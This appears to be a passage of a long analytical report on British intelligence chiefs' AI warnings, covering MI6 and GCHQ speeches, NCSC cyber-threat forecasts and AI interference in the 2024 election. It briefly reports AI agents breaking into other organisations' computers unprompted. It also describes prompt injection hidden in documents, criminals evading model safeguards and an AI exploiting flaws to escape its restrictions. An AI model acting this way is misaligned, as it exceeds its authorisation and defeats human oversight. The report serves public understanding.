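The bigger weakness is that testing before release does not deal very well with recursive self-improvement. A company can use a model for research for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. If control fails in that period, a test just before release comes too late. Newsday reports that she urged developers to open their labs as well as their technologies, and Burnham suggested that outside experts might work inside the companies. Both ideas address the problem better than a final check, but they demand much more of the companies.

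Money is another limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* that Metreweli said the AI Security Institute receives 0.004% of global AI spending, or £1 in every £25,000. The institute does not need to match the industry's spending, because testing a model costs far less than building it, but this ratio gives some idea of how many models it could examine properly.

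### Human decisions and the G20

Her request that humans stay involved in key decisions was the easiest to accept but the hardest to define. Europeans TODAY summarises it as people, rather than software, answering for high-stakes decisions. Burnham had made human control the first of his guardrails. Neither she nor Burnham settled how much the human has to do. Anthropic had a human watching when its models led research, which might satisfy the principle or might be the kind of thin supervision it should rule out. A rule would have to specify which decisions count, how much time a person gets to consider them, and whether that person can realistically say no.

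She also said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of leading economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a global agreement on "AI for Good". Burnham called the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. The government promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of possible international standards before the G20 met in Miami. Agreements of this sort are not normally legally binding, and not all members were as concerned about AI as Britain. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reports that on the day of the speech the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded by stressing what AI could do for medicine, food and water. He said AI was "like any technology" and needed proper direction.

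Metreweli expected regulation to lag behind AI, so she asked people not to "wait to be compelled" and to develop "an adaptive moral framework" instead. But a company that voluntarily delays a model for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. None of her requests would forbid a company from using AI to build better AI.

### Did she lead the government or speak for it?

Burnham's statement and Metreweli's speech came five days apart and have a lot in common.

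| Subject | Burnham, 30 November | Metreweli, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | The world could be approaching it | "Imminent" |
| Control | Humans must always retain it | Humans, "not algorithms", must keep it |
| Incidents | Developers should report them quickly | Britain and China should agree on reporting |
| Testing | Independent experts should check developers | Independent evaluators should test models before release |
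| Dangerous abilities | Keep AI away from bad actors | Put defenders first |
| Diplomacy | An agreement through the G20 | The same, and direct talks with China |
| Hotlines | Absent from Downing Street's statement | With China |

Most of the evidence suggests that Metreweli was voicing government policy. Burnham had already said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had used the phrase "AI for good" on the Monday. When he told MPs where his position had come from, he mentioned the companies, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. Metreweli credited him and the King with recognising that regulation would lag. The Foreign Office, whose minister answers for MI6, published her speech jointly with the service.

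The case that she led rests mainly on her remarks about China and her use of the word "imminent". The Prime Minister's statement did not mention China. She addressed Beijing directly, called its government's voice "valuable" and proposed a hotline. This is unusual for the head of a service that spies on China, but less so given that MI6 also talks to adversaries with whom ministers would rather not be seen. By calling recursive self-improvement "imminent", she dropped the caution that both Burnham and the institute had kept.

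Neither point suggests that Metreweli's position differed much from that of ministers. They probably approved her public offer to China, and they had a good reason to let her make it, because Beijing could ignore a spy chief's suggestion without snubbing the Prime Minister. "Imminent" may just be a speechwriter's shorthand. Metreweli was most likely presenting the government's policy to a foreign audience and trying out one addition, the hotline. She may have influenced that policy in private before Burnham announced it, but the public record doesn't show whether she did.

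## GCHQ's speeches and published assessments on AI-enabled cyberattacks

In Doha, Metreweli forecast broad cyber disruption, which is GCHQ's field rather than her own. GCHQ's directors mostly discuss AI in general terms, but analysts at its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have published forecasts with dates and probabilities, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### Fleming, Keast-Butler and the "unstoppable force"

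Sir Jeremy Fleming, GCHQ's director until May 2023, tended to describe technology as a contest between countries. In a lecture at Imperial College London in April 2021, he said the West faced a "moment of reckoning" because leadership in important technologies was moving east. He left six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so explaining generative AI to the public fell largely to his successor, Anne Keast-Butler.

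Keast-Butler spoke in Birmingham on 14 May 2024 at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference. In *CYBERUK 2024*, Keast-Butler (2024) said that generative AI was "outpacing the expectations" even of the people leading its development. She set out three jobs for GCHQ: helping to build security and safety into AI, finding out how adversaries use it or plan to, and using it to improve GCHQ's own work. She said people were already misusing AI. Fraudsters were using it to draft convincing emails, sex offenders to make increasingly severe child abuse material, and others to improve their ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. Most of the speech was about other things, including China, which was getting more of GCHQ's resources than any other single mission.

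Her lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, published in full in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), was more urgent. She said Britain and its allies had a "narrowing window" to stay ahead in technology and data. Her most concrete remark on frontier AI was that it was "rapidly unearthing fault lines in technologies our society relies on". She didn't name a product or say how many flaws had been found, but outside evidence supported her. According to CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had recently reported that advanced models had passed earlier benchmarks for finding flaws on their own.

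GCHQ's chief asked businesses to act immediately and everyone to make cyber security "ten times more urgent". She also mentioned a national AI cyber defence system. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* reported that the system would take up to five years.

Her description of AI as "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" made the headlines. CyberScoop and SecurityWeek's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI ‘an Unstoppable Force’ and Warns About Russia* both opened by joining it to a remark about weapons just short of war. In the lecture, the remark about weapons came early and concerned algorithms, while "unstoppable force" came later and led into a sentence about risks. She probably meant that nobody could halt the technology's advance, since she went on to say that people had a duty to "harness and secure it for good". Even so, "unstoppable" fits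 poorly with the limits that Burnham and Metreweli asked for six months later.

### The January 2024 assessment

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, assessed how AI would change the effectiveness of cyberattacks over the following two years. It drew on secret intelligence, academic work and information from companies. It did not cover attacks on AI systems themselves, and it assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as a system able to surpass people at most intellectual tasks.

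*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* mainly concludes that AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume of cyberattacks and heighten their impact. It expects uneven gains and grades them for each type of attacker, in ascending order, as minimal, moderate, "uplift" or significant.

| Stage of an attack | Most capable states | Other states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novices |
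|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Tricking people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The analysts expected AI to help most with social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away. A model could write a fluent message in the victim's language, without the spelling mistakes that often expose a fraud. Novices would gain most because they started with little skill. AI could also summarise data quickly, which would help attackers work out what was worth stealing.

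The analysts expected AI to help much less with the more technical parts of an attack. Finding unknown flaws and writing software to exploit them would still depend on human experts, and a model would need good examples of malicious code to learn from. They saw a "realistic possibility" that the most capable states had enough of this code to train a model. They thought advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025.

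The NCSC also judged it "likely", meaning a chance of 55–75%, that AI would add to the threat from ransomware. In a press release the same day, it said that AI was "expected" to do so, which sounds firmer.

The analysts ended with a test of their forecast. They wrote that if attacks became more numerous, complex and damaging, this would indicate that attackers had managed to use AI effectively. This is not a very good test, because a war, a rise in the price of cryptocurrency or a new criminal gang could also increase attacks.

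### The May 2025 assessment

The NCSC published its next forecast on 7 May 2025. According to Tech Monitor, the minister Pat McFadden told that year's CYBERUK conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", so a fuller secret version presumably existed.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* covers the use of AI for breaking into computers and leaves out influence operations. It no longer assumes that there will be no breakthrough, and says that "technical surprise is likely". This is candid, and it also gives the NCSC an excuse if its forecasts prove wrong.

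In January 2024, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre assessed that AI would help attackers most with social engineering. Its May 2025 report, "Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027", instead judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

Nobody has yet fixed some of these flaws, and usually only skilled attackers can find them. When a company does release a fix, it also reveals the flaw, and attackers race to exploit it against anyone who has not installed the fix. The time between disclosure and attack had already shrunk to days, and AI would "almost certainly" shrink it further. This is a particular problem for critical national infrastructure, where some equipment has weak security.

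The analysts again assessed different types of attacker separately. They expected only the most capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups would use models that anyone could buy or download. Skilled criminals would look for ways around the models' safeguards and sell the results to less skilled criminals.

The analysts thought fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027. They expected that attacks would still need skilled people, who would automate more of the steps.

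Five of the six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly". Some are so general that they could hardly have turned out wrong. One was that there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and many that did not. The same would have been true of new threats in any year since companies first connected computers to the internet.

### What officials reported in 2026

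Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow in April 2026 that the agency was still handling about four "nationally significant" incidents a week. Tabahriti (2026) reported for Reuters that the majority of the most serious incidents now came directly or indirectly from hostile states, although ransomware was still the most common risk. Horne called the combination of fast-moving AI and tension between states a "perfect storm" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances*, 2026).

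In his RUSI lecture on 17 June, he said the NCSC had dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May. He believed states were behind about three quarters of them, or roughly 150. According to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), he wanted people to call cyber security a "contest" rather than a "risk". The change of word matters because a company that decides to tolerate a risk still faces an opponent looking for a way in.

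Five days later the Five Eyes agencies warned in a joint statement that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) called the statement rare.

Horne warned again on 3 November, when he launched the NCSC's annual review. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that he spoke of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. As evidence, he said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in a month. He blamed organisations for years of "doing tech on the cheap", which had left old flaws for AI to find. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise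 in attacks.

Three weeks later, in the NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three of the agency's staff described attacks using AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting them. Attackers had taken software that security companies use to test defences and connected it to cheap open models, or to commercial models through illegal resellers.

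The agents exploited no new weaknesses and used tools already available to ordinary attackers. Their advantage was that they were quick and thorough, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so defenders could spot them, at least until someone builds stealthier ones. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. Some attacks took services down and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

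The NCSC reported in late November that a rise had begun in September, although nobody had seen one at the start of November. The most likely explanation is delay, since victims take time to discover and report an attack, and officials probably drafted the review in early autumn.

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came at the end of the month. Burnham's comparison of November's reports of AI-assisted attacks with those of the previous six months implies that November had at least six times the monthly average for that period. But he gave no totals, so the number of reports in November may still have been small. In early December the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that the progress of frontier models changed the risk for every organisation.

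### The annual figures

While these warnings grew stronger, the NCSC's published totals fell.

| Year to the end of August | Incidents the NCSC helped with | "Nationally significant" |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025) gives the figures for 2025 and the 89 for the year before. The 430 follows from Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) gives the figures for 2026.

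The fall from 204 to 80 is hard to reconcile with what Horne said in April. Four incidents a week from the start of September would have come to about 130 by the time he spoke, well above the total of 80 for the whole year. The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, or Horne may have been using a different count. The table is therefore not reliable evidence that serious attacks fell by more than half. The earlier jump from 89 to 204 is also somewhat suspect, for similar reasons.

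The 2026 figures also stop on 31 August, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Until then, most successful attackers still relied on stolen passwords, known flaws and deceiving people. Attacks could do huge damage even without AI. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a 2025 attack, and the NCSC's account of it, as Constantin reports it, does not mention AI.

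### Which forecasts held

| Forecast | Probability word | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *2024:* AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Probably right, but the figures don't separate out AI |
| *2024:* Advanced uses will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | Held, on the public record |
| *2024:* AI will make it harder to fix flaws before attackers use them | Highly likely | Held |
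| *2024:* Capable groups will sell AI tools to others | Almost certain | Held in substance |
| *2024:* AI will add to the ransomware threat | Likely | Impossible to score |
| *2025:* AI will improve old methods more than it creates new ones | Highly likely | Holding |
| *2025:* Finding and exploiting flaws will be the most important use | Highly likely | Holding |
| *2025:* Fully automated advanced attacks will appear by 2027 | Unlikely | Looks too slow |
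| *2025:* Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Impossible to score |

The first forecast was the most prominent and is hard to score. The number of incidents that the NCSC helped with barely changed between 2024 and 2025, while the number it called nationally significant more than doubled. These figures are weak evidence that AI increased the impact of attacks but not their volume, because the NCSC only helps with the more serious cases, may have had no capacity to take on more, and did not publish how many involved AI. In a 2024 press release for Horne's first major speech, the NCSC said that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks, but this repeated the forecast almost word for word and added no evidence.

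The most impressive judgement, made in 2025, was that AI would matter most for finding and exploiting flaws. It was specific and replaced an earlier view, and a year later Keast-Butler and Horne both described exactly that. The forecast that AI would speed up old methods has also held up well. Horne said in November that the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", and the blog post on AI agents made the same point.

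The analysts correctly predicted that attackers would get AI tools, but they were partly wrong about how. They expected capable criminals to build the tools and sell them. Some criminals did resell access to models, but the attackers of late 2026 got much of what they needed from software made for defenders.

The judgement on automation has held up worst. The analysts expected that skilled attackers would still need to be involved. By autumn 2026, attackers were using agents that searched for weaknesses, tried them and learned from failure with little human help. AI companies had also reported that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to. The NCSC could still defend its wording, which referred to "advanced" attacks and so may not cover noisy agents using familiar tools. "Unlikely" also allows a 25–35% chance, so a single example would not prove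 the analysts wrong. But anyone who planned their defences around that judgement would have prepared for slower attackers than the ones they faced.

The 2024 analysts also underestimated the pace of AI progress, but more forgivably. They expected AI to give little or no help in making malicious software, except to novices starting from a low base and possibly to the most capable states. Their two-year forecast period ended in January 2026. By March, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model had the hacking ability of a nation state. The analysts had warned that a breakthrough would change their view of these skills, so they correctly identified how their forecast would become outdated, though not when.

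The NCSC made the forecasts and supplied nearly all the evidence for judging them, which is a serious limitation. It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Noisy AI agents are easy to recognise, so the NCSC may be missing quieter use by the most capable states. It may also be counting some ordinary automated attacks as AI-enabled. Outsiders cannot tell whether the net result is an overcount or an undercount.

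Officials also disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In the annual review, the NCSC said the "structural advantage" would remain with defenders, because they own the systems and can change them. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers and a co-author of the post on AI agents, thought AI was likely to help attackers more in the short term. Both can be right, since Chismon was talking about the near future and the review seems to describe what defenders could eventually achieve.

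### Written forecasts and speeches compared

The main advantage of a written assessment is that readers can prove it wrong. The analysts gave a subject, a date and a probability, and assessed states separately from novices. Readers can compare the 2024 and 2025 texts to see what the analysts changed their minds about. Keast-Butler's speeches cannot be tested this way. She said in 2024 that AI was outpacing expectations and in 2026 that the ground was "shifting fast", which may both be true but are too vague to be proved false.

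The probabilities in the NCSC's forecasts tend to change when they are reported. RUSI's account of Horne's June lecture gave the NCSC's forecast for 2028, about attacks on old technology, as "likely" (55–75%), while The Record quoted it as "highly likely" (80–90%). The Record is probably right, because it puts the phrase in quotation marks. Tech Monitor also weakened a judgement from the 2025 assessment, changing "almost certainly" to "likely". The NCSC's own press office, by contrast, has overstated a forecast. The NCSC's annual review called it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, but the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) gives no probability and describes Britain as "facing" AI-powered attacks on infrastructure "within two years".

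Assessments are slow to appear, though. The second came more than fifteen months after the first, and the third, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028, came about a year and a half after that. Frontier models became good at finding flaws between the second and third, and Horne could say so in a speech without waiting for analysts to finish an assessment and officials to clear it.

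A speech also shows what the person in charge wants done, and sometimes how the agency spends its money. A speech revealed that GCHQ spends more on China than on anything else, which no assessment would have disclosed. Horne's figure of three quarters for state attacks on infrastructure also first became public in a lecture. A director can discuss subjects that assessments are designed to leave out. At Bletchley, Keast-Butler briefly described Russian cyberattacks alongside sabotage and the threat to undersea cables.

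The November post on AI agents falls somewhere between a speech and a published assessment. Staff who handle attacks wrote it while the attacks were happening, so it is probably the best public description of them. But the claim of "a marked rise" comes with no figure or baseline, so it is as hard to check as the claims made in speeches.

### GCHQ's silence on loss of control

Keast-Butler did not warn in either speech that AI systems might escape human control. She came closest at Bletchley, where she mentioned "greater system autonomy" and said that people had a duty to harness AI "as AI gains increased autonomy". A listener worried about loss of control could take that as a hint, but she went on to talk about protecting national security, the economy and "our way of life", which could apply to almost any threat.

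The 2024 and 2025 assessments do not cover AI systems that break into computers on their own initiative either. They could not easily have done so, because their analysts sorted threats by the people behind them. The 2024 table has a row for how strongly each group intended to attack, and an AI system acting on its own would have no place in it. When the 2024 analysts mentioned AI that surpasses people, they were considering how it would improve malicious software, so they still saw it as a tool.

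The 2025 assessment describes one way an owner can lose control of an AI system. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that the system reads, and the system may then follow those instructions instead of its owner's. The assessment says hostile groups would "almost certainly" exploit such weaknesses. But this is misuse, since the owner loses control to another person.

Several ordinary explanations could account for GCHQ's silence on loss of control. Government gave that question to AISI. The NCSC's job is to tell organisations how to protect their computers, and a hospital, for example, can install a fix but can do nothing about recursive self-improvement. GCHQ's director speaks rarely, and the law restricts what she can disclose. In October 2025 McCallum named GCHQ among the organisations that people would expect to be thinking about the problem, but it had no obligation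 to publish any such work.

GCHQ's silence on loss of control doesn't show that it thinks the risk is small. Keast-Butler's silence in the Bletchley lecture is slightly more informative, because she had an obvious opportunity to raise the subject. She was speaking at the site of the 2023 AI safety summit, which she mentioned. She also referred to the recent speeches by the heads of MI5 and MI6 and said that the three of them "see the world in similar ways". McCallum had raised loss of control in his speech, but she chose to talk about software flaws instead. At most, this suggests that in May 2026 she thought software flaws were the more useful thing to tell the public about.

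The two subjects are also more closely related than GCHQ's public statements suggest. A system that is good at finding flaws for a criminal could also exploit flaws to get past its own restrictions. If it then broke into a British organisation, the NCSC would be among the first to investigate.

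## Warnings about AI interference in the 2024 general election

Most of the chiefs' warnings about AI concern harms that have not happened yet or that outsiders cannot see. The warnings about the general election of 4 July 2024 are the main exception. Officials said beforehand how they expected people to misuse AI, and researchers, regulators and MPs looked afterwards for signs of this. They found some fakes but no evidence that these changed the result.

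### Who warned of what

The most detailed official warning came from GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. In the press release for its Annual Review of 14 November 2023, the NCSC (2023) made three forecasts about the next general election, which had to take place by January 2025. People would "almost certainly" use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to generate fabricated content. Hyper-realistic bots, which are software-run accounts that pose as people, would make disinformation easier to spread, though the NCSC attached no probability term to this forecast. Deepfake campaigns were "likely" to become more advanced as the vote approached.

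All three were about what people would do with AI, not whether it would change anyone's vote. The NCSC also played down the novelty of the threat. In a passage of the review quoted by the security company Phishing Tackle, the agency said that paper voting made British elections much harder to interfere with, and that the main danger was AI's ability to "enable existing techniques".

Before Canada's 2025 election, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the NCSC's equivalent, went further and forecast an effect. Its *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) put the chance that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the vote at roughly 10–30%. The NCSC's forecasts included no comparable estimate, so no election result could have proved them wrong.

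Newspapers added the missing claim. Landi (2023), in The Independent, ranked the threat in the headline, *AI among biggest threats to next UK general election*. City AM's *'Election bot takeover'* asked whether bots and deepfakes could "steal" the election and said the NCSC had warned of this.

Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, mentioned "rapid advancements in tech" in the press release but not the election. Ken McCallum of MI5 had talked about AI and public opinion at Stanford a month earlier, but reporters did not quote him saying anything about a British vote.

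Of the three service chiefs, Anne Keast-Butler came closest to warning about AI interference in the election. On 14 May 2024, eight days before Rishi Sunak called the election, she told the CYBERUK conference that people were using AI to "spread disinformation, and erode trust in democratic institutions". She added that 64 countries were voting that year and that GCHQ was helping to keep elections secure. She was describing existing misuse, without naming a country where it was happening, and made no forecast about Britain.

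In February 2024 James Cleverly, then Home Secretary, warned that people working for hostile states could use deepfakes to try to sway the general election. The warning that AI might affect the outcome came from him and from headline writers, while GCHQ and its analysts had made narrower claims.

### The fake recordings of Starmer and Khan

Faked recordings of two well-known British politicians had already appeared before the NCSC published its forecasts. In October 2023, on the first day of the Labour Party conference, an account on X posted a recording in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to be abusing his staff. Conservative MPs were among those who said publicly that it was fake.

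The second recording appeared in November, just before Armistice Day, when Britain commemorates its war dead. In it Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, seemed to belittle the commemorations and to say that a pro-Palestinian march should take priority. Khan later said that the clip had almost caused "serious disorder", as Margetts (2024), in *The AI election that wasn't*, recalls. (Margetts, an Oxford professor who also works at the Alan Turing Institute, places the clip in the London election of May 2024, but it circulated six months earlier.)

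Both fakers chose audio over video, probably because it was easier. Voice-cloning software needs samples of a person's speech, and hours of any senior politician's speech are available online. Audio also avoids the errors in lips and hands that can expose a fake video. Listeners expect a secret recording to be of poor quality, so flaws that would expose a fake public speech are unlikely to make them doubt a supposed leak.

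The Khan clip was more dangerous than the Starmer clip, and was quite possibly the most harmful political deepfake in Britain in this period, although it had nothing to do with an election. People fooled by the Starmer clip could think less of him and perhaps remember it at an election many months away, but the Khan clip gave those it fooled a date and a place to express their anger. Counter-protesters did clash with police in London that weekend, though they had plenty of other reasons to be there, and nobody has shown that the clip brought any of them out.

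Computing's *Inquiry to explore digital security of UK elections* reported that people had also targeted Sunak with fakes by early 2024, when a parliamentary committee began an inquiry into election security.

### The bodies that protected the vote

The Defending Democracy Taskforce was the senior body. The Security Minister chairs it, other ministers and officials attend, and it reports to the Prime Minister through the National Security Council. Below it, the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit (JESP) brought officials together to prepare for particular elections.

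Neither body could order a fake to be removed from the internet. Under the government's *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials*, candidates who found deepfakes of themselves could report them to the platform and to their party. They could also tell the returning officer, who runs the local election and would then contact the Electoral Commission and the police. If a fake seemed criminal, the guidance advised candidates to go directly to the police.

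The Electoral Commission, which regulates elections, had little power over content either. It told MPs in December 2024 that it can require campaigners to put an imprint on their material showing who is behind it, but generally cannot regulate the material's content. It had agreements with social media companies to flag falsehoods about the voting process, such as a wrong polling date. Those agreements would not cover a fake recording of a candidate insulting her constituents.

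Police gave candidates security briefings through a scheme called Operation Bridger. In July 2025 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers, said in a letter that 1,084 people had attended, some of them standing in for a candidate. There were 4,515 candidates, so at most 24% attended in person. A related scheme paid for private security at 532 events. The NCSC had also started a service that warns politicians and other people at high risk when it detects an attack on their personal devices or accounts.

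Much of this was protection against violence and hacking. It would help against a spy stealing and publishing a candidate's emails, but much less against deepfakes, because someone can make one from public recordings without access to the victim's phone.

Weeks before polling day, Stockwell and Babuta (2024) complained in *Ticking Time Bomb* that political parties still had no clear guidance on using AI. They wanted the Taskforce and JESP to rehearse responses to deepfakes with local officials, the media and social media companies. The Joint Committee accused the technology companies of an "uncoordinated, siloed approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee criticises big tech response to election threats*.

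Calling the election also ended the committee's inquiry. Its chair, Margaret Beckett, wrote to Sunak the next day with provisional findings, including a recommendation to make political deepfakes illegal. Lord Browne, who had sat on the committee, told the House of Lords the following January that nobody had replied (Parallel Parliament, *Defending Democracy Taskforce Debate*, 2025).

### What the Alan Turing Institute counted

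The best-known figures on AI interference in elections come from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research group at the Alan Turing Institute. In May 2024 its researchers looked at 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were due in 2024, and found AI-enabled interference in 19 (17%). This percentage underestimates how common interference was, because some of the elections had not happened yet.

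The researchers looked for an effect on results by checking whether AI had stopped an expected winner from winning, and found only limited evidence of this anywhere. This test is unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. The final polls in the British election overstated Labour's lead by several points, so the effect of a deepfake that swayed one voter in a hundred would have been indistinguishable from polling error.

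CETaS returned to the subject in September 2024, after the British vote. According to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*, its researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that these cases meaningfully affected any of the results.

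The British count was based on what journalists, fact-checkers and others published about AI in the campaign, so it includes fakes that spread widely enough for someone to write about them. It would miss a clip that circulated only in private WhatsApp groups in one constituency. It also counts each case equally, whether ten thousand people saw it or two million.

Stockwell described some of the cases to MPs in January 2025, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*. Networks with links to the Russian state posted xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages to promote the Kremlin's positions to British voters. British users made deepfakes of politicians to mock opponents and derail discussions. Others made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom said they felt distressed. There were also benign uses. One candidate, for example, campaigned through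 a chatbot called AI Steve, which took questions from the public and helped turn them into policies.

The centre published its third study in November 2024, after the American presidential election. Its researchers wrote that AI-enabled disinformation had not "measurably altered an election result" in places including Britain, the European Union, Taiwan and India (quoted in Gilbert + Tobin, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*). They counted far more viral cases in the United States than elsewhere, but *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) reported no measurable impact there either.

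Stockwell gave MPs two reasons why AI interference had no effect. AI produced only a small share of the misleading material, most of which took older forms such as false statements by politicians and influencers. And people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so the deepfakes reinforced opinions more than they changed them.

The lack of evidence of an effect does not show that there was none. To measure an effect properly, researchers would have to compare voters who saw a fake with similar voters who did not, which requires data from the platforms. Companies have been restricting access to this data. Meta, for example, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track what people shared on its sites.

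A rough calculation still gives some idea of how large the effect could have been. Margetts cites a Turing Institute survey in which about 6% of respondents recalled having seen a political deepfake. If a deepfake changed the vote of one in twenty of them, which seems generous, and all of them moved in the same direction, that would shift 0.3% of the national vote. Labour won by about ten percentage points. The survey could understate exposure, since people would not report deepfakes they believed were real. A much smaller effect could also decide an individual seat. Labour won the London constituency of Hendon by 15 votes, and nobody could rule out that false online content, AI-generated or not, changed the result there.

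### What the regulator and Parliament added

In the Electoral Commission's survey after the election, 61% of respondents said they had seen misleading information about parties' policies, and 52% about candidates. Such widespread reports, compared with only 16 viral AI cases, support Stockwell's point that most deception did not involve AI. But 18% said they did not know whether they had seen a deepfake.

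In the Commission's survey of candidates, 55% of respondents reported some kind of harassment, intimidation or abuse, and almost a quarter had avoided social media at least once for fear of it. One candidate said they had been screamed at in the street because of online disinformation, and another had been punched in a pub over a false story. The Commission did not say that AI was behind either story, but the cases suggest that disinformation can cause harm that vote counts don't show.

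Its staff found instances of language models producing false or misleading information about the election, a problem that none of the officials' warnings had covered. The companies removed most of it when told. Such errors can happen without deliberate interference, when a chatbot answers a voter's question incorrectly.

The government told the Joint Committee that the election had faced no "major information operations or cyber incidents". It presumably did not count the Russian Facebook pages as major. The committee welcomed the news but warned that the next election might be less secure. It also quoted Rory Cormac, an academic who had told the previous committee that the bigger danger was loss of trust in the outcome, whether or not foreigners had affected it. The committee therefore wanted the Taskforce to monitor how interference affects trust and participation. Dan Jarvis, the Security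 Minister, had acknowledged this risk but had given no details of anyone measuring it.

The NCSC's forecasts held up fairly well against this record, though they were easy to fulfil. People did use AI to fabricate content, as they already had before November 2023. It is hard to say whether bots made disinformation easier to spread, because researchers often could not tell whether AI had written the bots' posts. Margetts thought this was true of the bots in the British campaign. Deepfakes probably did become more advanced, since the software was improving everywhere. So far as anyone can tell, the events described in Cleverly's warning and in City AM's version of the NCSC's warning did not happen, but this does not show that either warning was wrong, since both were about what could happen.

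### Why the measured effect was so small

The simplest explanation is that people overstated the threat. Changing someone's vote is difficult, and even political advertisers with large budgets and no need to hide often fail. Margetts cites research on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which found that tailoring a message to a person's characteristics made it no more persuasive than the model's best general message. This slightly weakens McCallum's 2026 concern about individually tailored propaganda, though models have improved a lot since that research. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, also found that AI disinformation campaigns across 2024 were rarer and less effective than most people had expected.

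Another possibility is that the defences worked. Platforms had tightened their rules on targeting political advertisements, which Margetts thinks is partly why the parties' own targeting was so unsophisticated. Carr and Köhler note that people quickly exposed the best-known fakes in the United States and Taiwan, and the same happened with the Starmer recording. The British government's own preparations seem to deserve less credit, because at least three quarters of candidates missed the briefings and the parties had no guidance on AI. If the defences had stopped a serious campaign, it would probably have left some trace, such as a mass removal of accounts. The government's statement fits better with few serious attempts than with many that failed.

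Hostile states may not have tried very hard to interfere in the 2024 election. Labour was far ahead in the polls, and both main parties supported Ukraine, so Russia had little to gain from helping either. The Joint Committee expects Britain's growing role in European security to make interference more attractive. If it is right, the low level of interference seen in 2024 is a poor guide to the next election.

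Another objection is that everyone measured votes, which are easy to count, rather than trust in what people see and hear, which may wear away over years. Over 90% of people in the Turing Institute survey worried that deepfakes could increase distrust or manipulate public opinion, about fifteen times as many as remembered seeing one. Most of that worry must have come from hearing about deepfakes. People had learned to suspect deepfakes even where nobody had made one. Mark Matlock, a candidate for Reform UK, had a profile picture that looked edited with AI. A rumour spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse.

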